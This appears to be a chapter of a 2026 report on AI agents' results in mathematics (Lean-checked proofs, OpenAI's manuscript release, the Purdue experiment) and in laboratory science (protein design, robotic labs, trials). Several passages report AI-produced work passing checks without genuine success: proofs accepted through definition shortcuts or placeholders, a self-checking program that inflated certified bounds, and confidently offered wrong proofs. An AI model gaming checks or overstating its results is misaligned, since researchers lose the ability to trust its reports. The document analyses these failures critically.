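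## What agents have produced in mathematics and theoretical work

Mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as it has a correct proof, whereas a software fix protects nobody until users install it. Proving a theorem takes no laboratory or volunteers, and a proof assistant can check the argument whoever wrote it. Tomašev and colleagues expect fields whose results a computer can check to advance faster than fields that need physical tests, and mathematics and theoretical computer science fit the first description best.

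Mathematics also suits the training of models, because answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on a test of simple arithmetic problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mathematics in 2026 therefore probably shows agents at their best, and the same models will probably achieve less in other sciences.

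### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI models could solve problems of about contest level. A month later, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Public models confidently offered proofs for all ten, and two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

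On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, most people who worked on the problem had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. The model kept extending known techniques in search of a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the full output, attributed the result to "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical methods (quoted in Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*). His explanation is close to Ptacek's account of agents searching for software flaws.

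Larger results followed from August. The table gives the computing behind them where the companies or outside observers have reported it.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Agents | Time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | More than 66% of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis lie where it says they all do | About 60 subagents | – | 31 million tokens |
| August | Ten open problems | – | – | About $2,000 at list prices |
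| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can break down | About 10,000 | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | 130 billion tokens |
| 6 October | 372 groups of results | Mostly one per problem | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each | – |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with one mathematician | About six weeks | – |

Models handle text in pieces called tokens, and four tokens make about three words. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost of $2,000 but doesn't make clear whether that covers all ten problems. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, takes it as the cost of each problem.

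The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here ν measures how thick the fluid is, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. OpenAI's agents constructed a smooth force under which the flow breaks down in finite time. The version without a force, which most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem", is a separate question. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the run would cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars, with a guess of about one million for OpenAI's own cost.

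Before the agents' work, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for making a fluid break down with an irregular force. Buckmaster and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had extended it to smooth forces in two related systems. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after the company heard of their progress, but OpenAI denies that his work influenced it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

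Agents advanced on the Riemann hypothesis three times in four months. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some easily located cases, every point where the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part is always exactly 1/2, so that all these zeros lie on one line. The hypothesis controls how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.

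By 2020 mathematicians had shown that about 42% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros do. The model generated more than 600 ideas and raised the figure to over 66%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in October OpenAI proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Before that, the known zero-free region had narrowed higher up the line. On 20 November Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis and a generalised version of it.

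Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right way to carry them over. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes in a letter that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This was a partnership, whereas OpenAI says most of the October results came from one prompt each.

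The October release also contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that no fast method can always distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can, unless P equals NP (that is, unless every problem with easily checked answers also has a fast solution). Computer scientists had already worked out consequences of the conjecture, including one for the problem of splitting a network into two parts so as to cut as many links as possible. The standard fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible cut, and the proof implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

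### How a machine checks a proof

A Lean proof begins with a statement written as code. The rest of the code must derive that statement through permitted steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a few axioms. The kernel is short enough for people to inspect. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A persuasive style might sway a human referee, but it doesn't affect the kernel's check.

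Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and checking it took a day. Volunteers confirmed that all the files compiled and that the proof used no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They also ran several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven not to accept a wrong argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of checked mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

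The comparison with Mathlib mattered as much as the kernel's result. Soon after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%, but warned that the check still had to show that Alpöge had proved the intended hypothesis (bdnews24, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician*, 2026).

Lean can't detect when a formal statement differs from what its author intended. Someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might accidentally write a condition that covers only numbers that are both even and odd. No such number exists, so the statement is true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Or they might define "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. Any even number n is then 1 + (n − 1), a sum of two "primes", and Lean will accept that proof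 too.

Gusev and Bernal Neira collect evidence that such failures are not rare. In one research swarm, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because the proofs relied on a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, which makes the placeholder easy to catch, but a faulty definition does not appear on that list. A 2026 audit of Lean benchmarks found hundreds of defects, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing could meet. In a formalisation of kinetic theory, reviewers found a statement that was true only because its class of test functions contained only the zero function.

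These figures come from particular swarms and benchmarks, so they don't give an error rate for the famous results. The risk also depends on who wrote the statement. Mathlib had its own version of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude could not have made the problem easier by changing the statement. For an obscure question, whoever formalises the proof often has to write the definitions too. Someone must then read those definitions, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

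Lean also checks only what somebody has formalised. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript contained the error and the other two depended on it. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that none of the three had Lean proofs.

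Seventeen changes to 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it covers only what the company found on its first day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Specialists may also have little use for a correct result. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

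### How many attempts succeed

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of an agent's ability unless readers also know how many problems it tried. Four searches from 2026 give both the number solved and the number tried.

| Search | Problems tried | Results offered | What checking found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, public models | 10 | 10 | 2 correct |
| Erdős problems | 700 | 212 | 200 graded: 63 correct, 13 meaningful |
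| Problems mined from 51,000 papers | About 6,500 | 77 | 15 reviewed by experts; one result already known |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups | 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised within a day |

Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise the second and third searches. In the Erdős screening of 700 problems, about a third of the graded solutions were correct and 6.5% were meaningful, so graders had to read about 15 candidates for each meaningful one. The meaningful solutions covered 13 problems, and most were rediscoveries of known results. Reporting the 13 without mentioning the 700 screened or the rediscoveries would have made the result sound far more impressive.

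The success rates aren't directly comparable because the problems differ. First Proof is the fairest test because the mathematicians fixed the problems beforehand, but it has only ten. It is unclear how OpenAI arrived at its 4,000 questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians thought some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model itself may have posed them. If so, it may have favoured questions it was likely to answer, and a success rate of one in eleven would overstate its ability.

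Counting failed attempts, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each group of results if each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, which is still very little. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. He also thinks claims about single prompts should count as unverified until outsiders can run the model, Dent reports. With a list of failures, mathematicians could try the same problems on the next model and see how the success rate changes.

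### The Purdue experiment

Most researchers can't afford ten thousand agents and don't work on famous conjectures. In late summer 2026 Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, tested what agents on ordinary subscriptions could do on everyday theoretical problems when given no scientific ideas.

Each run began with a description of its scope. The scopes ranged from a single topic, quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems (a use of quantum computers in optimisation), to a whole field, mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers). In every run the agents chose which questions to work on.

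The agents usually collected the relevant papers themselves before starting research, and could search for more. They had mathematical software, permission to install anything else they needed, and full access to the machine they ran on. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that they gave security less thought than it deserved, and advise others to use a separate machine.

The agents were instructed to make substantial, original and correct contributions. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to correct any problems it found. They also had to keep negative results, and to treat a publishable result as a milestone and keep working. In later prompts, they were told to write papers, prove selected results in Lean and continue after interruptions. Five new reviewers read each stage of a paper, and the cycle repeated until they found no major problem.

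Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and agents running one company's model checked the work of agents running the other's. Thousands of agents took part, all on one machine. The four subscriptions cost $800 a month in total. At per-token prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. The researchers estimate that the runs spent most of their time waiting for usage limits to reset.

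The agents produced material for 45 potential papers. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, nine shared one long summary, and 14 existed only as notes.

| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 |

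The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, and nobody has carried out any of them. Most of the theoretical results are small extensions of published work, such as a sharper constant in a known bound. A few are more ambitious. One draft disproves a published conjecture about approximating products of variables and includes a Lean proof of its main result. Another item, also with a Lean proof, finds that a published analysis of a quantum algorithm fails in two places.

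Gusev and Bernal Neira read part of this material, without saying how much, and found no major scientific error. They had not yet checked whether the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts, or established how many results are new or useful. They estimate that the remaining work would take about 160 working days, at three days for each of the 53 items, and think this is probably too low.

One case shows why agents' checks of their own work need to be audited. Agents first reported certified bounds on 269 of 289 standard test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that their checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the certificates were valid, though none of the original bounds turned out to be false. A new run raised the number of valid certificates to 203. The agents caught the error before any person looked, which is encouraging, but this kind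 of audit could still miss a mistake that all the agents share.

Producing such work now appears to cost less than judging it. At metered prices, the 45 potential papers cost about $330 each. At a hypothetical $500 a day for a researcher's time, a three-day review would cost $1,500. Judging the catalysis proposals also requires running the experiments.

Gusev and Bernal Neira had spent the first part of 2026 building tools that kept a person in charge of every step. None of those tools was developed far enough to evaluate, while the unsupervised runs gave results within a day. Better models arrived in the meantime and may explain much of the difference, but some of the results on quantum methods came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been public for almost two months. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that their supervision had been holding the agents back. This fits poorly with Liang's view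 that human effort must grow with the length of a task, although a person still has to decide which of the 45 papers matter.

### A backlog, or a faster field?

Much of the year's output looks like a backlog of problems that nobody had worked through. One of OpenAI's ten August results was that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two public models proved it in ordinary chats after the announcement. People already knew which question to ask and what the answer was, which helped, but the proof was still within reach of public models.

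Scientific American traces the key step in one of the summer's results to ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the October proof about the zeros of the zeta function used many ideas that people had already toyed with, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. A given model can make only a limited number of useful combinations of the existing literature, and it makes the easiest ones first.

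Good new conjectures also appear slowly. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians form them while struggling with old ones, which teaches them what is worth asking. If an agent settles a problem in three hours, nobody struggles with it. The hundreds of solutions in October are therefore probably a one-time gain. The supply of results like Purdue's should last, because every new paper offers something further to extend, though each result is worth much less than a famous theorem.

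Some of the solved problems had not been neglected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that another of the August results, on quantum games, answered a question his colleague Henry Yuen had worked on as a student. Better models and bigger budgets have also kept adding to the list of solved problems. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes result came only weeks later, with far more computing.

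As with the search for software flaws, each new model can bring a burst of results, but the bursts will continue only while models keep improving or companies keep paying for the work. Marcus relays the argument that academic mathematics is one of the smallest markets, so companies may lose interest once the publicity fades.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that agents can do more than combine known ideas. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Keating's first impression is that the proof is completely different from October's. But Maynard has noted that no person fully understands it yet. According to Defector, other mathematicians have already cut the code from 17 million lines to 300,000 and then to 76,000, which should make it easier to study. If they find a method in it that works on other problems,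 the proof will speed up later mathematics.

The clearest lasting gain has been in formalising proofs so that computers can check them. Mathematicians took more than a decade to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, and finished in 2014. OpenAI formalised its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Buzzard describes the change in a post reproduced on skybrian-links (2026). A doctoral student's project had nearly formalised one part of class field theory, a major theory about numbers, within a year. On 26 June, a mathematician at OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of the unit-distance counterexample, five weeks after the company announced the result. Mathematicians would keep this ability even if models stopped improving, and later proofs can build on the checked results.

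People working with agents may be getting faster too. In late November, Aaronson described Yupan Liu's AI-assisted proof that two messages are enough to give a certain kind of quantum proof its full power. He wrote that it would have been one of the top results of 2025 in his field, yet he had to remind himself that it had happened (Freedom Bunker, 2026). One example doesn't establish a rate, but his reaction shows how quickly people can now lose track of good results.

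Theoretical physics has been harder for agents. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, so the failure is weak evidence of what agents can do in physics. Even if the attempt had produced a theory, Lean could have checked only its mathematics, and physicists would still have needed an experiment to learn whether it describes nature.

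## What agents have produced where experiments are needed

Most sciences, including physics, depend on measurements that no proof assistant can replace. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biology and medicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed, but Zitnik thinks the full cycle, in which an experiment leads to a revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal".

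### From a question to an approved drug

A drug project starts with reading and a hypothesis, for example that blocking a certain protein would slow a disease. Researchers design molecules that might block it, make them, and test them on proteins and cells until they have a candidate worth developing. Animal tests then show whether it is safe enough to give to people. Human trials usually run in three phases. The first mainly checks safety in a small group, the second looks for signs of benefit, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, reviews the evidence.

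| Step | Typical time | What agents shorten today |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, hypothesis, design and laboratory work, up to a candidate drug | Five to six years | Most of the reading, planning and analysis, and some bench work |
| Animal safety tests | One to two years | Mainly planning and paperwork |
| First-phase trial | Several months | Mainly paperwork |
| Second-phase trial | Several months to two years | Paperwork and perhaps recruitment |
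| Third-phase trial | One to four years | Paperwork and perhaps recruitment |
| Regulator's review | Six to ten months from accepting the application | Preparing the application |

The time in the first row can shrink a great deal. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a company that used AI to find a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and says it reached a candidate in 18 months. The times in the later rows have changed much less. Tomašev and colleagues write that a newly proposed molecule can face a decade of further testing. If it does, the project takes at least ten years however fast discovery is, and cutting the first stage from 5.5 years to 1.5 shortens the whole project from 15.5 years to 11.5, or by about a quarter.

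### How much faster research could go

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up the research that comes before trials. They divided a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and counted only carrying out the experiment as physical. They then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most fell into either a lower group, below 3 times, or an upper group, above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for thinking. They used the lower group to estimate that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of work, and the upper group to estimate that much more capable AI might speed up thinking 100 times and physical tasks 25 times.

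The largest reported speed-ups often come from comparing a machine with an unrealistically slow person. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist spending half a day on each. But the system handled 16 samples at once, and a chemist who needed 688 results would also prepare them in batches. Delays outside the laboratory can also erase much of the time saved. In one protein-engineering project, researchers thought that continuous operation could finish the work in one to two weeks, but with shipping delays it took six months, compared with six to twelve months by older methods.

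The study also allows for time that nobody can compress, such as waiting for cells to grow:

total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + incompressible time

Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of laboratory work | Project length | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | Twice | 19.5 months | 1.8 times |
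| 100 times | Unchanged | 12.2 months | 3 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.6 months | 10 times |

This is Amdahl's law with a different speed for each kind of work. In the last row, waiting takes up 83% of the project. If all twelve months not spent thinking were spent waiting, as in a study that follows patients for a year, the largest possible speedup would be about 3 times instead of 10.

Hebenstreit and colleagues then asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the highest estimates to projects they had led. The projects had taken six years on average, 73% of it spent thinking. All seven who answered the question thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high for designing experiments, and seven of the eight thought the estimates were too high for forming hypotheses and for running experiments. The sample is small, and the researchers answered in 2025, before the agents that produced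 the mathematical results of 2026. Their doubts about hypotheses now look weaker than their doubts about experiments.

Some of the waiting comes from institutional procedures rather than biology. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. Agents could help with the forms and reviews, but institutions would also have to decide faster.

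### What the projects of 2025 and 2026 produced

The projects below all involved experiments, and none had produced a treatment or material in use by early December 2026.

| Project | Proposed | Confirmed in the laboratory | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proteins for five targets | 322 designs chosen for testing | 35 attached to their targets | Tests of effect and safety |
| Anthropic's proteins for 15 targets | Designs for all 15 | Working designs for 14 | Tests of effect and safety |
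| OpenAI's analysis of mouse-brain genes | Explanations for 1,947 gene disruptions | No new explanation | Laboratory tests |
| Chalmers' yeast laboratory | 1,933 hypotheses | Several interactions | Evidence beyond one species |
| Molecule.one and Google's chemical reaction | 384 planned experiments | A reaction that works on many starting materials | Use by other chemists |
| PoLARIS, a materials laboratory | 120 recipes in 12 hours | Brighter light-emitting materials | Industrial development |
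| Explore Science's psychology studies | Three studies | Three mostly null results | Independent repetition |

The Purdue group's proposed catalysis experiments, which nobody has run, would belong beside the mouse-brain explanations.

### Proteins that attach to a target

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. To design a new protein that does this, researchers need a three-dimensional shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids, the chemical units of a protein, that will fold into that shape. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design both using only reasoning and code.

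In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 relied more on other models. It received the structures of five targets, with the attachment site marked on each, and wrote code to generate protein shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed the sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. Onava, OpenAI's laboratory partner, tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 18 of the 35 were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

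At a success rate of 10.9%, a laboratory would need to test about 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, if designs succeed independently. Testing that many is inexpensive by the standards of drug research. If Onava divided the 322 designs evenly among the targets, the rate for TrkA was about 1.6%, and a laboratory would need to test about 190 for the same chance. The average rate is therefore a poor predictor of how hard the next target will be.

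Anthropic had reported higher success rates in August, of about 22% to 35%, and Claude's designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to Horsman (2026) in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. Claude ran the specialised programs that protein designers already use, guided by roughly 30,000 tokens of expert instructions. The largest run took 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and Horsman guesses that laboratory testing cost more than $100,000. He thinks a good laboratory could have done the same a couple of years earlier, and the real change is that people without five years' training may now be able to do it. The two companies' rates aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the targets and on how strictly each team filtered its designs.

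UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. In a separate test, OpenAI's models proposed new sequences for small proteins already known to attach to a target. For one target, MDM2, 75 of 88 sequences worked, but for three new shapes only 14 of 107 did. The drop is consistent with that suspicion, though new shapes are harder for any method. In OpenAI's favour, for one new shape the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching.

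Attachment is also an early step. A protein can attach to its target without blocking it, or provoke an immune reaction, and only further tests can rule these problems out.

### Two thousand agents and one dataset

Smith uses OpenAI's mouse-brain analysis to show what many agents can do at once. The data came from an experiment that other people had already finished. Scientists had used CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. PerturbAI (2026), the company behind the dataset, released it in March. In October, nearly 2,000 agents analysed it in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026).

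One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting the gene coincided with more activity in genes involved in making cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research on cells that fail to transport cholesterol properly and respond by making more. Another lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to control cell growth. Disrupting Tsc2 changed certain neurons much more than disrupting Tsc1 did, as ITHome's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports.

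The follow-up tests compared reports, without yet testing the biology. Experts read 20 pairs of reports, each with one from the swarm and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the swarm's report in 75% of their judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, and the rest were ties. In the largest comparison, the swarm cited more than 700 papers and the single agent cited 11. These results support dividing the work among agents, but experts may prefer a fuller report even when its explanation is wrong.

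Smith, on Noahpinion, called OpenAI's research "a possible breakthrough treatment for neurodegenerative disease", which goes well beyond the evidence. He also called this and similar examples minor and preliminary, which is much more accurate. To test the DCTN1 idea, researchers would have to disrupt the gene again and see where the cholesterol goes.

### Laboratories run by robots

Self-driving laboratories are closed-loop laboratories, like those DeBardeleben describes, in which robots do the bench work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that language models make these laboratories easier to set up but make mistakes more serious, since a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

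PoLARIS, built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities, mixes chemicals in tiny droplets and measures the light each product gives off. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and made its lead-free materials brighter. The scientists had chosen the ingredients and the goal. Industrial use would need more development and testing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية*.

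A material's novelty is harder to establish than its brightness. A-Lab is an earlier robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, and its published claims about how new its materials were and which ones it had made had to be corrected in January 2026. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that the equipment and software can work together, and gives no count of new materials.

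In the yeast project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, the system did more to choose the research questions. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts about brewer's yeast for patterns and produced 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids change the yeast's response to chemical stress. The researchers chose hypotheses about five amino acids to test, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Agents built on GPT-4o planned the experiments, and robots grew the yeast for about 20 hours, with ten cultures for each condition.

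Some of the system's predictions were correct, including that arginine would make caffeine more harmful to the yeast. It also predicted that lysine would make the yeast more sensitive to high sugar, but lysine protected it instead. In several tests with formic acid, the control substance worked as well as the amino acid. The researchers did not count those cases as successes, according to *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026). People still prepared solutions, moved some plates between machines and checked the plans for safety.

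On 2 October 2026, chemists from Google and the company Molecule.one asked Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's own system, Maria, for a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join the remaining parts. The systems proposed a reaction within three days and later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists then corrected the plan. Most of the first experiments failed because two ingredients were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed.

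One experiment without the troublesome ingredient worked, and the team used it to plan another round, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. By 1 November they had confirmed the reaction on a wide range of starting materials, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку*. A month from question to tested reaction is quick, but planning took only half an hour of it.

Agents are still unreliable even at planning experiments in some fields. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on designing and planning molecular cloning, the routine work of copying a piece of DNA into a cell. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting passed only about 31% of attempts. Each attempt costs only a few dollars, so it can be repeated, but someone has to recognise the good plans before the laboratory spends weeks on a bad one.

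### An experiment on people

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that ran psychology research with human participants. Most of the researchers worked for Explore Science, the company that built the system. They gave the agents two online tasks, one testing visual memory and the other testing how well people rotate shapes in their minds, and a questionnaire about how vivid people's mental images are. The agents chose the questions, designed the studies, calculated how many participants they needed, analysed the data and wrote three papers. People obtained ethics approval, launched the experiment by hand and monitored it.

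The system recruited 288 participants for the first study, of whom 277 produced usable data. That study found no link between people's performance on the memory task and on the rotation task. The second study found that people with more vivid mental images were no more influenced than others by what they had just seen. The third found almost no relationship between the precision of people's visual memory and their broader spatial reasoning.

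All three studies used the same data. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, more than it had, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship. Expert reviewers praised the statistics and background reading but found that the papers misdescribed theories, contained contradictions and made claims that went beyond the data. When the researchers reran the third study five times from the same question, the agents reached the same broad conclusions, but that doesn't make up for the shortage of participants.

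Each study took about 17 hours of processing and cost $114 in computing. Participants received about $4,500, 13 times the computing cost of all three studies. An ethics approval time of 50 days, in the lower part of the range that Hebenstreit and colleagues report, would be about 70 times as long as one study's processing.

### The furthest a drug had got

The pulmonary fibrosis drug in Hebenstreit and colleagues' example had gone much further than anything in the table. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI systems, not today's agents, to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. By 2025 the drug, rentosertib, had completed a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little.

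That is evidence from patients, but a short trial of 71 people can't establish that a drug works. Getting from a candidate to that result took several years, so the 2026 designs could not have reached the same point by December, even if some eventually become medicines.

### Better experiments and slow biology

Supporters of robotic laboratories argue that agents can choose experiments well enough to need far fewer of them. Owkin's *towards ai scientists that learn from the lab* reports that agents given the results of each round found 166% to 185% more of the genes behind a change in cells than random selection did. Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Self-driving laboratories have long used statistical methods to choose experiments, and comparing agents with those methods would better show what agents add.

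Robots also save time by working in parallel. Testing all 1,933 yeast hypotheses with ten cultures each would fill about 200 standard 96-well plates, not counting controls. At 20 hours per plate, running them one at a time would take five and a half months, while running ten at a time would take less than three weeks. Ross King, the senior researcher on the yeast project, expects autonomous laboratories to transform research because they can explore living systems faster and more systematically, according to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026).

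Parallel work can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. Fifty such experiments with yeast would take at least 1,000 hours, or six weeks, and human cells and mice take much longer. Choosing experiments better could shorten the chain, so results like Owkin's matter more than the number of robots. Supporters would add that most questions don't need fifty experiments in a row.

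Laboratory robots are another limit. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) explains that specialised systems often do little more than adjust proportions within a fixed procedure. Basic research changes its procedures constantly, so few laboratories can justify the cost of these systems. Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues hope that general-purpose robots will eventually work with ordinary equipment. For now, graduate students still fix the machines, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

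The sceptics have their strongest case in clinical trials. A trial that needs 600 patients, enrols 25 a month and follows each for a year takes three years. If agents doubled the rate of enrolment, it would take two years, and even if they enrolled everyone on the first day, it would take one. Tomašev and colleagues think AI may help with recruitment, but expect distrust and distance from hospitals to keep some people out of trials.

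Regulators can shorten the follow-up by accepting an earlier measurement, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient lives longer. Agents might find better early measurements in existing medical records. But researchers can only find out whether an early measurement predicts survival by following patients long enough to see who survives, and they have to do that for each new kind of treatment.

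## Whether faster research speeds up itself

A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas a new drug doesn't speed up the next clinical trial. This matters because the bursts of results that new models bring in security and mathematics will continue only while models keep improving, and self-reinforcing growth requires that improvement to accelerate.

The strongest form of the claim relies on a loop. Agents do AI research that produces better models, and those models make better agents, which speed up the next round of AI research as well as work in security and science. AI companies call this loop recursive self-improvement. Progress in security and science would not have to speed up itself, because the acceleration would come from improvements in AI.

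### The condition for growth

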